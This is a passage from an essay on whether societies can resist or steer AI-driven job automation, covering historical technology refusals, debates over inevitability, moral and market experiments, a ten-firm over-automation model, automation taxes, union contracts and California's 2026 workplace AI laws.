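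In 1996, Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, after 277 attempts. Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018, so cloning a person is probably possible, but nobody has credibly shown that they have done it.

Dozens of countries forbid human cloning, and a doctor who tried it would risk prison or the loss of a medical licence. Many people also find the idea repugnant, and failed attempts would probably lead to miscarriages and sick children. The benefits are also small. People who cannot conceive can usually turn to fertility treatment, donated eggs or sperm, or adoption. A government that cloned its best scientists would have to wait at least 20 years for the clones to grow up and train, and they might prefer other work.

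Cloning is therefore weak evidence that people can resist a technology that offers quick benefits. It does show that people can refuse a technology for decades without a world government, as long as few of them have a strong reason to use it.

### What made refusal possible

The refusals had several conditions in common.

| | Amish districts | Tokugawa Japan | Human cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people refused | Cars and, in most districts, field tractors | Better guns for war | Births by cloning |
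| Outside rivals | No military threat, some business competition | No serious threat of invasion until the 1850s | No country gains quickly by cloning first |
| Substitutes | Horses, hired drivers, small engines | Swords and old guns | Fertility treatment, donors, adoption |
| Enforcement | Confession, expulsion and shunning | Licences and control of gunsmiths | Criminal law and medical licensing |

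Each condition makes it easier to refuse a technology or riskier to adopt it while others refuse. The rulers who blocked machines for fear of riots could also punish offenders, but many of them had dangerous neighbours. These few cases cannot show which condition matters most, and they are all refusals that lasted. Japan after 1853 is the most useful comparison because its refusal ended after the foreign ships arrived, even though the government could still punish offenders and the licences were still in place.

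A software company has few of these advantages. Its rivals can take its customers within months, and it cannot shun a competitor that automates.

### The case that the future is fixed

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, argue that such refusals only postpone the inevitable. The three founded Mechanize, which aims to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can slow but not stop. In their view, physical limits and economic incentives largely determine which technologies people develop and in what order, so the only real choice about full automation is whether to hasten it or leave it to others.

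Their argument combines three claims that need different evidence: that somebody will invent a technology once it becomes possible, that everyone will end up using it, and that it will replace people instead of helping them work.

### Whether someone will invent it

Inventors often arrive at the same idea independently. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each discovered the same way of extracting aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran jet engines in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues add that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and that OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

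They also point out that when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found irrigated farms, street grids, money and tax officials much like those in Spain, although the two civilisations had developed separately for over 10,000 years.

Luke Drago, who co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, replies that such societies also differed. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but did not use carts. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable animals, but Drago points out that people can push a cart or a wheelbarrow, and that the Incas loaded their llamas' backs instead of harnessing them. Carts would have been of little use on the Incas' steep, stepped roads, so the Incas may have loaded their llamas only because of the terrain. Terrain is a weaker explanation for the Maya, who also had no carts but built wide, paved roads, one of them over sixty miles long and almost straight.

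Drago gives two other examples. The ancient Greeks built a geared device for astronomical calculations, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. So an invention can appear and then vanish for centuries. A list of inventions that people made twice also leaves out the things nobody has invented, which no one can count.

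The order of invention is easier to influence. Drago argues that governments subsidised renewable energy for years before it could compete with coal, and that this helped to make it cheap. He exaggerates in saying that it produces close to half of all electricity, since the worldwide share is about a third, but the subsidies did make solar power cheap sooner. He also notes that OpenAI began as a non-profit funded by donors who expected no return. On this evidence, someone usually invents a valuable technology soon after it becomes possible, but people can affect when it becomes possible and what else exists by then.

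### Whether everyone will use it

Barnett and colleagues list several failed bans. Catholic monarchs censored the printing press but could not stop Protestantism. Britain prohibited the export of industrial machines, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s, the United States tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within five years, as the software spread over the internet. These bans had to stop outsiders from copying something easy to copy, when the outsiders had strong reasons to copy it. An Amish district has an easier task because it only has to restrain its own members.

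Their strongest example is nuclear weapons, which are so much more powerful than the alternatives that many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. Countries could not prevent the invention, but only nine have these weapons today, and most of the others that could build them have chosen not to. The number of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, and nobody has used one in war since 1945.

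Barnett and colleagues concede that governments may be able to delay or regulate a technology, and argue only that nobody can forgo one that offers quick and overwhelming advantages. Drago objects that this theory cannot be disproved, because they can say of any technology people rejected that its advantages were too small. The objection is fair if they judge the advantages only after seeing whether people rejected the technology. But an observer in 1700 could have seen that better guns would be of little use to Japan's rulers while no enemy threatened them, and could have predicted that this would change if one did.

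Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that the theory treats humanity's ability to act together as fixed. He accepts that people coordinate poorly today, but thinks they are getting better at it and that a civilisation able to act deliberately could choose among technologies. He describes a race between people building tools for coordination and people making human labour worthless. He may be right about the long run, but if better coordination takes a century, it will come too late for a technology that arrives within decades.

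Believing that an outcome is inevitable can also help bring it about. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people who expect AI to transform society feel pressure to get there first. They trace part of this expectation to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 cited the human desire for competitive advantage as one reason to expect machines that surpass people. If each developer goes ahead only because it is sure its rivals will, they might all have stopped if each had believed the others would stop.

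The historical record therefore supports the second claim only in part. A technology tends to spread everywhere if its users gain quickly at the expense of those who refuse it and if nothing else does the job nearly as well. AI may well meet both conditions in business and war, so the argument should be taken seriously. But AI does not necessarily meet them in schools or courts, where customers and rivals have much less influence.

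### Whether it must replace people

Barnett and colleagues support this claim mainly by comparing costs. A cleaner with a better vacuum can still clean only one room at a time, while a factory could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to help workers while its abilities are limited and to replace them once it can do the whole job, because firms that still need people will not be able to compete.

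None of the historical examples shows that human nature leads to machines displacing people. The telephone, the jet engine and cheap aluminium all created work for many people. Even the comparison between Spain and Mexico shows only that people found similar solutions, and both societies depended on human labour.

Drago thinks AI that helps people could remain competitive. It has more potential customers, since there are more workers than employers, and developers could improve it faster by learning from all of them. He also proposes AI systems that know one person's skills and work only for that person, and very capable tools for narrow tasks. His company, Workshop Labs, is developing the first kind, so he has a commercial interest in this future, just as Mechanize has in the other. He admits that the market for such tools would shrink if too many people lost their incomes first, and that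 he cannot guarantee success.

He is less convincing when he says that people who believed full automation was inevitable would not need to recruit engineers for it. They might still recruit engineers to make it come sooner. Barnett and colleagues say openly that they want it sooner, because they expect it to bring medical cures and great wealth.

Whether machines replace people therefore depends mostly on what future machines cost, what they can do, and whether customers accept them. The past is a limited guide to this, because no earlier machine could do nearly every task. But it does show that replacement can come long after the invention that makes it possible. Almon Strowger patented an automatic telephone exchange in 1891, but the Bell companies, which ran most American telephones, did not begin replacing their operators with such equipment until about 1919 and did not finish until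 the late 1970s. A young woman who became an operator in a small town in 1920 might have kept her job for decades.

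## Could better character change the course?

Amish children learn that a useful machine may harm their community, and most later promise to live by rules based on that belief. Gandhi hoped for a similar change in motives across a whole economy when he proposed replacing greed with love. Some people would pursue such a change through moral teaching and others through drugs. Either way, owners would have to keep their new motives while competing in a market, and enough owners would have to share them to affect whole industries.

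### Papal teaching on AI and work

*Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a Vatican note on artificial and human intelligence, warns that a few powerful companies, "motivated by their own interests", could use AI to manipulate the public. But it mainly blames job losses on what Pope Francis called the "technocratic paradigm", the belief that technology alone can solve all the world's problems. It argues that people who think this way put efficiency before human dignity and end up treating other people as a cost to cut. This way of thinking is learned, so on the Vatican's account human nature is not the main cause.

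The note recommends that AI assist human judgement rather than replace it. Its passage on work does not mention competition between firms, so it offers little guidance to an owner who agrees but whose rivals have cut prices. It does call for laws that keep organisations accountable for how they use AI.

Francis's successor, Leo XIV, has put more emphasis on institutions. In May 2026 he issued his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter on Church teaching. According to PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto*, he called for robust regulation, asked developers to work for the common good rather than profit, and denounced a "culture of power" behind the AI race.

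On 9 November 2026, Pope Leo XIV spoke to employers, trade unionists and others at the Catholic University in Buenos Aires. Open Magazine's *Pope Leo XIV Warns Unregulated AI Puts Jobs and Workers’ Dignity at Risk* (2026) quotes his warning that a business that measures success only by profit becomes "a structure of sin that generates exclusion". Pope John Paul II had explained such structures in *Sollicitudo Rei Socialis* (1987). He thought they begin with individuals' sins, above all an all-consuming desire for profit and a thirst for power, and then become hard to remove and lead other people to sin. On this account, a structure can outlast the people who built it, much as Weber thought the economy came to compel people who had never shared the Puritans' beliefs.

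Infobae's *El mensaje del papa León XIV en la UCA* (2026) reports that Pope Leo XIV asked employers to overturn the technocratic logic through ethical investment, and acknowledged that they often risk their own wealth to create jobs. He also defended trade unions and said that public authorities must ensure algorithms don't replace human judgement or the value of a worker's effort, according to Diario Huarpe's *El papa León XIV y el trabajo*. An owner who alone resists the technocratic logic may lose customers to one who doesn't, so the appeal to employers probably depends on governments acting too.

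It is hard to tell whether such teaching changes what employers do. The research on chief executives with business degrees suggests that teaching can affect how managers treat workers, although those executives shared less with their workers. But they had spent years on a degree that leads to a well-paid career, while a pope giving a speech has an hour to ask employers to give up money.

### Drugs that change moral choices

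The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu doubt that teaching will work fast enough. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they argue that human moral psychology evolved in small groups with simple tools. People therefore care most about those close to them and about the near future, and are moved little more by a thousand deaths than by ten. Because modern technology lets people harm strangers on a huge scale, they conclude that scientists should look for drugs or genetic changes that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They were thinking mainly of weapons of mass destruction and climate change, but their description also fits a shareholder who never hears about the translators a company has dismissed.

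The philosopher John Harris objected in "Moral Enhancement and Freedom" (2011) that doing right is worth nothing unless people are free to do wrong. He feared that a drug that made wrongdoing impossible would take away that freedom, and he preferred to improve people's reasoning and knowledge. Persson and Savulescu reply that naturally kind people are no less free than others. An employer whose drug only makes her care more about her workers can still decide to dismiss them, so Harris's objection is much weaker against that drug than against one that prevents her from making that decision.

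Existing drugs do neither reliably. In an experiment by Molly Crockett and colleagues (2015), people could give up money to spare themselves or a stranger mild electric shocks. Those given a placebo gave up about 35 pence per shock to protect themselves and 44 pence to protect the stranger. Those given one dose of citalopram, a common antidepressant, gave up about 60 and 73 pence. The drug increased both amounts by about 70%, so it made people more averse to pain in general without making them care more about the stranger relative to themselves. A single dose of levodopa, a Parkinson's drug, removed the extra concern for the stranger.

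The hormone oxytocin once looked more promising. Michael Kosfeld and colleagues reported in 2005 that people who inhaled it trusted strangers with more money. Carolyn Declerck and colleagues (2020) repeated the test with 677 people and found no overall effect. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues (2011) reported that oxytocin made Dutch men favour their own group. If that is right, oxytocin might lead a manager to protect her own staff but not a rival's workers.

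Even a better drug would work only if people took it. Owners who already care about their workers might volunteer, but the greediest would have the most to lose. In a 2008 article, Persson and Savulescu suggested that safe moral enhancement should be compulsory if scientists ever develop it. But a government strong enough to medicate every employer could much more easily tax or regulate automation.

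### Whether good motives survive in markets

People may already have better motives than their behaviour in business suggests. The economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested this in "Morals and Markets" (2013), using surplus laboratory mice that would otherwise have been killed. Some participants chose alone between taking €10 and having a mouse killed, or taking nothing and letting it live. Of these, 46% took the money.

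In an experiment by Falk and Szech, some participants traded in pairs. Each seller had charge of a mouse, which died if the seller and buyer agreed on how to split €20. In these pairs, 72% of sellers were willing to accept €10 or less, as were 76% in a larger market with nine sellers and seven buyers. When people decided alone whether to let a mouse die for money, Falk and Szech had to offer them nearly €50 before about as many agreed. They concluded that markets erode moral values.

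Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir (2023) repeated the main comparison and got the same result, but disagreed about the cause. The traders had faced the decision over several rounds, while people choosing alone had faced it once. The researchers added treatments to separate the two explanations and found that repetition, not trading, explained the decline. This is little comfort to workers, because a manager who keeps them this year will face the same choice next year, when the machine is cheaper.

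Christoph Huber and colleagues (2023) asked many research teams to design their own tests of whether competition makes people behave less morally. They randomly assigned 18,123 people to 45 of the designs. On average, competition made people behave slightly less morally, but the results varied greatly between designs, so a single experiment, such as the one with mice, is a poor guide to markets in general.

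Bartling, Roberto Weber and Lan Yao (2015) set up a market closer to an ordinary shop. Sellers could offer a cheap product that took money from a third person outside the trade, or one that cost more to make and did less harm. Many Swiss participants sold or bought the less harmful product, which fetched a higher price. They continued to do so when the researchers increased competition between sellers or gave buyers less information.

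Outside the market, Chinese participants showed as much concern for others as Swiss participants did, but within it they traded significantly more of the harmful product. Similar motives therefore led to different outcomes, perhaps because the two groups had different ideas of what is acceptable in business. In both countries, buyers showed less concern for the third party than people did in a comparable choice outside a market.

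These experiments show that a market need not eliminate concern for others. But the participants played for small sums and could not go bankrupt, so the results are better evidence of what people are willing to do than of how long a firm could afford to do it.

### "Someone else would do it anyway"

An owner may justify replacing workers by saying that a rival will do it if she doesn't. Falk, Szech and Thomas Neuber (2020) tested a similar excuse by putting people in groups of eight. If even one member agreed to take money, eight mice died. Suppose each member refuses 54% of the time, as people choosing alone did in the 2013 experiment. The chance that the other seven all refuse is then 0.54⁷, or about 1%, so one person's refusal will almost certainly save no mice. More people took the money in these groups than when each person decided alone whether one mouse died, and their beliefs about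 whether their own choice mattered explained much of the difference.

The excuse that a rival would do the same doesn't always work. Bartling and Özdemir (2023) found that people used this kind of excuse when there was no norm against the selfish act, but not when most others regarded the act as immoral. Most people probably see buying a cheaper machine as ordinary business, so owners who replace workers are likely to find the excuse persuasive. Even if teaching made no individual owner kinder, it could make the excuse harder to use by persuading the public that dismissing people for a tiny saving is wrong.

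How much each trader can trade matters too. In most of these experiments, a trader could buy or sell only one unit, so someone who refused a trade often prevented it. Andreas Ziegler, Giorgia Romagnoli and Theo Offerman (2024) let traders exchange several units, so the least scrupulous could take the trades others refused. Moral restraint then disappeared completely, mainly because traders reasoned that somebody else would make the trade. Many real firms can expand this way, especially those that sell software.

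When people act together, it is harder for any of them to use the excuse that one person's refusal makes no difference. The open letter that employees of AI laboratories published in July 2026 may have had this advantage over separate protests.

### How much owners would have to care

The ten-firm model lets us calculate how much concern for others would be enough. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) assume that each owner cares only about her own profit. The calculation here, which is not in their paper, extends their model by giving each owner a weight *θ* on her rivals' profits. At *θ* = 0 she ignores them, and at *θ* = 1 she minds a rival's loss of a dollar as much as her own.

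Each task she automates costs her nine rivals 0.315 in lost sales. An owner who counts a share *θ* of her rivals' loss therefore automates

*α = 0.665 − 0.315θ*

If all ten owners have the same *θ*, the results are as follows.

| *θ* | Share of tasks automated | Change in profit per task | Workers' income per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.5% | 0.012 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 58.6% | 0.033 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 50.8% | 0.049 | 0.64 |
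| 0.75 | 42.9% | 0.058 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 35% | 0.061 | 0.76 |

Automation falls to the 35% that the firms would choose together only if everyone's concern is complete. But with partial concern, at *θ* = 0.5, owners eliminate half of the over-automation and recover three-quarters of the profit it costs them, because they first stop automating the tasks that do the sector the most harm.

This is an odd kind of virtue, because *θ* measures concern for rival owners, not for workers. An owner with *θ* = 1 acts like a member of a perfect cartel and still automates 35% of tasks. Popes and philosophers usually ask employers to care about workers. Each automated task costs workers 0.70 after they have found other jobs or received benefits, so an owner who ignores her rivals but gives her workers' losses a weight of *φ* automates a share of 0.665 − 0.70*φ* of tasks. A weight of 0.45 reduces automation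 to 35%, the same level as complete concern for rivals, and a weight of 0.95 stops it altogether.

### When a caring minority can last

Suppose some of the ten owners have *θ* = 1 and the rest have *θ* = 0.

| Caring owners | Average automation | Change in a caring firm's profit per task | Change in another firm's profit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.5% | – | 0.012 |
| 1 | 63.4% | −0.038 | 0.023 |
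| 3 | 57.1% | −0.016 | 0.045 |
| 6 | 47.6% | 0.017 | 0.078 |
| 9 | 38.2% | 0.050 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 35% | 0.061 | – |

If one owner has a change of heart, automation falls by 31.5 percentage points in her own firm but by only about three in the sector. Her decision can therefore matter greatly to her employees while hardly affecting the course of the industry. Her rivals do not automate more to offset her restraint, so the excuse that someone else would do it anyway is false here. That excuse becomes true when rivals can take her customers and serve them with machines.

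If six of the ten owners care, each of their firms earns more than it would if none did, even though the other four take advantage of them. But each of the six could still gain about 0.05 per task by automating as much as the other four do.

A caring firm always earns 0.061 less per task than the others in its sector. If all ten firms in a sector earned 0.20 per task before automation and three have caring owners, those three now earn 0.184 and the other seven earn 0.245. The seven have a third more to spend on expansion, so the caring firms' market share is likely to shrink.

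Loyal customers could prevent this by paying about six cents more for work that would cost a dollar in wages. The Swiss buyers who paid extra to avoid harming a stranger make this plausible, as long as customers can tell which firms have held back on automation. Without such customers, those firms' owners must accept lower profits and slower growth while their rivals keep automating.

They must also refuse to sell. If firms sell for ten times their yearly profit, a caring firm is worth 1.84 per task. A buyer who raised its automation to 66.5% would earn about 0.234 per task each year, making the firm worth 2.34, so he could offer up to 27% more than its present value. An owner who has willingly given up 0.05 per task each year would have to turn down a one-time premium of up to 0.50 per task. If she refuses and leaves the firm to her children, they will face the same offer.

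## Could institutions change the course?

A law can bind all ten owners at once, and also anyone who later buys one of their firms. Suppose a mill owner in 1830 stops employing children at night, and her cloth then costs 5% more to make. If her rivals don't stop, customers can buy the same cloth from them for less. If Parliament forbids it in every mill, her rivals' costs rise too, and so does the price of cloth. She then loses sales only because some customers buy less cloth or import it.

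### The Factory Acts

Britain changed factory working hours by law, through the Factory Acts. The campaigners included the MPs Michael Sadler and Anthony Ashley-Cooper, later Lord Shaftesbury, and some manufacturers in Lancashire and Yorkshire, according to UK Parliament. Adult workers also stood to gain from limits on children's hours. Spinners needed children to join broken threads, so a mill could not easily keep running after the children went home. According to The Peel Web, a history site, one aim of limiting children's hours was to shorten adults' hours too, and so create more jobs for adults.

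An Act of 1831 limited people under 18 to 12 hours of work a day, but nobody had the job of enforcing it. The Act of 1833 barred most textile mills from employing children under nine and limited older children to 48 hours a week. It also forbade anyone under 18 to work between 8:30 p.m. and 5:30 a.m., according to the text reproduced in *1833 Factories Act*. The government appointed four inspectors, but they often could not check a child's age because England did not register births nationally until 1837.

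Some employers had a commercial reason to support the 1833 Act. Jane Takes On History's *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Child Labor* (2020) summarises the economist Howard Marvel's argument that the Act passed because textile manufacturers had gained political power. Large mills mostly ran on steam and depended less on children. Smaller mills ran on water, lost working time whenever the river ran low or flooded, and wanted children to work long hours to catch up. If the law raised costs by 2% in a steam mill and 8% in a water mill, for example, and the price of yarn rose by 5%, the steam mill's owner would make more money. Even if Marvel was right, the manufacturers were supporting a cause that other people had already made popular.

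The Acts limited working hours but did not restrict machines, and in one trade they led employers to use more of them. Marx quoted a factory inspector's 1858 report on woollen mills, where the law by then allowed children to work only half the day. Employers needed two sets of children to cover a full day, and many bought a piecing machine instead. With it, one older worker could do the work of four to six half-time children. Few people would regret that outcome for children, but a law that makes adults more expensive to employ without changing the price of machines could displace adults in the same way.

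### Six remedies in the ten-firm model

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas tested six remedies for over-automation. In the ten-firm example, each firm automates 66.5% of its tasks, although all would earn more if they stopped at 35%. The paper's formulas give these results for the same ten firms.

| Remedy | Example | Share each firm automates | Share the firms would choose together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.5% | 35% |
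| Retraining | Workers replace 60% of lost wages, not 30% | 68% | 50% |
| Universal basic income | Any amount | 66.5% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | Any rate below 100% | 66.5% | 35% |
| Profit-sharing | Workers receive all the profit | 63.6% | 35% |
| Agreement between firms | Five of the ten join | 52.5% (members), 66.5% (others) | 35% |
| Automation tax | 0.315 per task | 35% | 35% |

Retraining narrows the gap from 31.5 percentage points to 18, because dismissed workers who find better jobs keep spending. This makes automation less harmful, but each firm automates slightly more than before.

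A basic income goes to everyone, whether or not a machine has taken their job. One more dismissal therefore reduces a firm's sales by as much as it did before, so the firm makes the same choice. People are better off, but no job is saved. A payment only to displaced workers would act like retraining, since it would replace part of their wages.

A tax on profits also does not change the decision to automate. An owner who gains five cents by automating a task keeps 3.5 cents after a 30% tax, so automating is still profitable. Profit-sharing does slightly better, because workers spend part of the profit on the sector's products. Firms would not volunteer for it, because a firm would get back only five cents in sales for each dollar it shared.

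If five of the ten firms made an agreement, they would take into account half of the spending that their layoffs destroy, so they would automate less. An agreement among all ten would reach 35%, but each member could earn more by breaking it, and rivals cannot easily see how much a firm has automated. Competition law might also forbid the agreement.

An *automation tax* is a charge on each automated task, set to equal the harm that the task does to others. In the example, each automated task removes 0.35 of spending from the sector. The firm already bears a tenth of that itself, so the tax covers the rest:

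*τ = ℓ(1 − 1/N)* = 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.315

Automating a task now saves a firm 0.70 in wages but costs it 0.315 in tax and 0.035 in lost sales, leaving a gain of 0.35. The firm stops automating when integrating one more task would cost that much, which happens at 35% of tasks. For a worker who earns $60,000, the tax would be $18,900 a year.

The government would not have to get the rate exactly right. A tax at half the correct rate would recover three-quarters of the profit lost to over-automation, but a tax at twice the correct rate would leave owners about as badly off as no tax.

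Owners' support for the tax would depend on who received the money. The tax raises 0.11 per task. If the government returned this to the firms in equal shares, each would gain 0.061 from automation instead of 0.012. If it shared the money among all workers, who spend half their income in the sector, owners would gain only 0.006. Workers' income per task would rise from 0.53 to 0.87.

The tax is less special than the paper suggests. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that severance pay that workers bargain for reduces over-automation without ending it. But their formulas imply that if a law made every firm pay displaced workers 0.33 per task, each firm would stop automating at 35%, as it would under the tax. Because the model covers a single period, in practice the firm would have to pay a third of the wage for as long as the machine did the task, which is far more than ordinary severance.

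### Other reasons to tax automation

Even if automation does not reduce spending, there is a case for taxing it, because the United States taxes labour much more heavily than machines. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimate the effective tax on labour at 25.5–33.5%. The rate on software and equipment fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. This lower tax may lead a firm to buy a machine that is no more productive than a worker.

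They estimate that the best tax rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital. These would raise employment by 4% and make a special tax on automation unnecessary. If the rates of the 2010s stayed in place, the best automation tax would be 10.15%, and it would raise employment by 1.1%. Firms would then automate only where a machine cut costs by more than 10.15%. The machine that makes a unit for $2.70 instead of $3.00 saves only 10%, so firms would not adopt it.

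But that machine's cost falls by 20% a year. The tax would delay the switch by about six months from the day the machine first matched the worker's cost. The tax would protect the job permanently only if the machine's cost levelled off above $2.70.

Raising taxes on capital reduces automation in Acemoglu and colleagues' study but not in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's ten-firm model, because the taxes differ. Acemoglu and colleagues tax the return on machines, which makes them more expensive to use. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas tax the profit left after a firm has paid for its machines.

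The main objection is that such taxes would slow growth. ITIF's *The Case Against Taxing Robots* (2019), from an American technology think tank, argues that productivity was already growing slowly and that an economy with many people retiring needs more machines. Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* adds that cashiers replaced by self-checkout machines can do other productive work. Both points have some merit, especially where employers cannot find workers. But a 10% threshold blocks only machines that save less than 10%, so the economy loses little productivity on each task that stays with a person.

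Two other studies recommend much lower rates. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017; revised 2020, published 2022) proposes using the tax to help people in routine jobs who are too old to change occupation. If the government instead paid more to everyone on a low income, well-paid people would be tempted to work less and claim the money too. A robot tax weakens that temptation by raising routine workers' pay relative to other people's. The best rate in the paper's model is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the second decade and 0.6% in the third. It then falls to zero, because the older workers have retired and younger people have trained for other jobs.

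That conclusion assumes that young people can find occupations that machines don't threaten. If AI also does non-routine work, they may have no safe choice, and the case for ending the tax is weaker.

In *Should we tax robots?*, Dizikes (2022) reports that Costinot and Werning recommend a tax of 1–3.7% of a robot's value and think it could fall as robots become more common, since each extra robot would then affect wages less. In *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023), they based the rate on how robots had changed wages at different income levels. Their evidence includes American data on industrial robots from 1990 to 2007, which may have little bearing on AI.

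In the ten-firm example, AI does a task for 0.30, so a tax of 0.315 more than doubles its cost. Costinot and Werning's tax would add less than 4% to the price of a robot. The rates differ because the studies count different things as harm. The high rate depends on an assumed large loss of spending, while the low rates are based on wage data. A government acting on present evidence would have better grounds for a low rate, or for taxing labour less.

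### What counts as an automated task

A tax on automation needs a definition of an automated task. Suppose a translation agency's software halves the time each job takes, but a translator still checks every sentence. The agency might say it has automated nothing, since every job still has a human translator, while a tax inspector might say it has automated half of each job. If the agency owed tax only when it dismissed someone, it could avoid the tax by not replacing translators who leave. A new company that had never employed translators would have no one to dismiss, so it could undercut the agency without paying the tax.

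Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, compare seven ways of taxing automation and judge a tax triggered by layoffs hard to audit. They prefer a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies count when they bill customers. The billing records already exist, and the government could collect a percentage of each bill.

But their tax would apply only to final consumers, not to businesses that use AI to produce something else. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe would pay it, but a bank that replaces its call centre with AI would not. The tax might raise useful revenue, but it would give employers hardly any reason to keep workers.

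A fixed charge per token would also go out of date quickly, a problem that a percentage tax avoids. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites the writer Dave Friedman's observation that prices per token have fallen about two-hundredfold a year. A charge of $1 on a million tokens that cost $10 is a 10% tax. At that rate of decline, the same tokens would cost five cents a year later, and the charge would be 20 times the price.

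Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, suggest taxing companies on the AI services they buy, so the bank would pay. A large company could avoid this tax by building its own system, so they also propose a tax on data centres. Both taxes would apply whether the AI replaces a translator or helps her. Faivre and Cen also point out that an employer who replaces a person with AI stops paying payroll tax for that person, which funds pensions and health care. Rebelo and colleagues are less concerned about revenue, because in their model automation increases output enough to raise total tax receipts.

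Governments can withdraw subsidies for machines without deciding whose jobs the machines replace, because tax officials already know which equipment qualifies for a subsidy. South Korea has reduced its tax incentives for firms that install robots, as Dizikes notes, while the European Union considered a robot tax but did not enact one.

### Board seats, works councils and union contracts

Workers can also influence automation from inside a firm. German law gives workers' representatives a third of the supervisory board seats at many medium-sized companies and half at the largest. In 1994 Germany dropped the one-third requirement for newly incorporated stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for most older ones. "Labor in the Boardroom" (Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, 2021) compared companies founded shortly before and after the change.

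Companies with workers on their boards owned more equipment than companies without them, both in total and per worker, which suggests that the worker representatives did not block machines. These companies also outsourced less work and employed a somewhat more skilled workforce, but they did not pay higher wages for the same workers. The other board members can always outvote representatives who hold a third of the seats, so the study provides little evidence about what workers would do with a majority.

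Works councils, which employees elect to deal with management in a single workplace, show a similar pattern. Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini studied more than 20,000 workplaces across Europe and found that those with works councils or similar bodies were more likely to use robots. This is a correlation, and profitable firms might be more likely to have both. But the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that workers use their influence mainly to keep machines out. Workers may accept robots in return for retraining or safer work.

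German works councils can also make dismissals expensive. In most firms with more than 20 employees, they can insist on a *social plan*, which compensates workers when the employer cuts many jobs. A social plan works like the compulsory severance in the ten-firm model, though it usually pays much less.

Two American unions have won direct limits on the use of machines. The Writers Guild of America struck for 148 days in 2023. Under the resulting contract, studios could not treat AI as a writer or require writers to use it, and had to tell writers if any material they received came from AI. These rules protected writers' credit, pay and control over their work. The contract also set minimum numbers of writers for most television series, such as six for a season of 13 or more episodes. This protected jobs, because a studio that used AI to draft a script still had to hire the writers.

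Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024 and ratified a new contract in February 2025. The contract bans fully automated equipment until September 2030 and sets conditions for partly automated equipment. Employers reportedly agreed to hire an extra worker for each new crane of certain types.

Both unions negotiated with nearly all the main employers at once, so no studio or port operator in the group could gain by ignoring the rules. But the contracts expire, and they bind only those who sign them, so a person who makes films alone with AI and posts them online doesn't have to follow the Writers Guild's rules. The dockworkers have a stronger position because a ship bound for New Jersey has few other places to unload.

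### What the law restrains

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several laws on AI at work. From July 2027, one of them, SB 947, bars employers from relying "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee, according to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*. If they rely on one "primarily", a human must confirm the decision using the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files. The law does not define "primarily". CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* described the law more broadly, as a ban on relying on AI to decide to fire someone.

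SB 947 keeps a person involved in the decision, so it limits displacement from control but not from work. A company may still dismiss 500 people because AI can do their jobs, as long as managers make that choice. The human check may also be weak if the reviewer is as short of time as the loan officer was.

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025. It would have covered hiring, promotion and job assignments as well as dismissals, and protected contractors as well as employees, as National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains.

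A second law, SB 951, concerns layoffs. California already required employers to give 60 days' notice before laying off 50 or more people. From January 2027, if automation is a substantial cause, the notice must also list the jobs lost and the technology that replaces them, according to Mondaq's *Three New California AI Statutes*. Employers must also report some cases where they stop hiring because of technology, according to National Law Review's *California Signs Landmark New AI Workplace Laws on Termination, Layoffs and Surveillance*. The state will publish summaries and quarterly reports. The reports could eventually help officials define and tax automated tasks. They will be less useful if employers like Block blame AI for cuts that have other causes, or hide its role to avoid bad publicity.

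| Rule | What it restrains |
|---|---|
| Writers' minimum staffing (2023) | Displacement from work, until the contract expires |
| Dockworkers' ban on full automation (2025) | Displacement from work, until 2030 |
| German social plans | The speed of displacement, by raising its cost |
| South Korea's smaller tax incentives | The speed of displacement, by raising the price of robots |
| European Union data protection law (2018) | Procedure: people can usually refuse important decisions made only by machine |
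| California's SB 947 (from July 2027) | Procedure: a human must confirm some dismissals |
| California's SB 951 (from January 2027) | Procedure: employers must disclose why jobs have gone |

The strongest limits in this table on displacing workers come from union contracts, which cover few people. The laws that cover millions mostly regulate how employers displace workers.

### When work moves abroad

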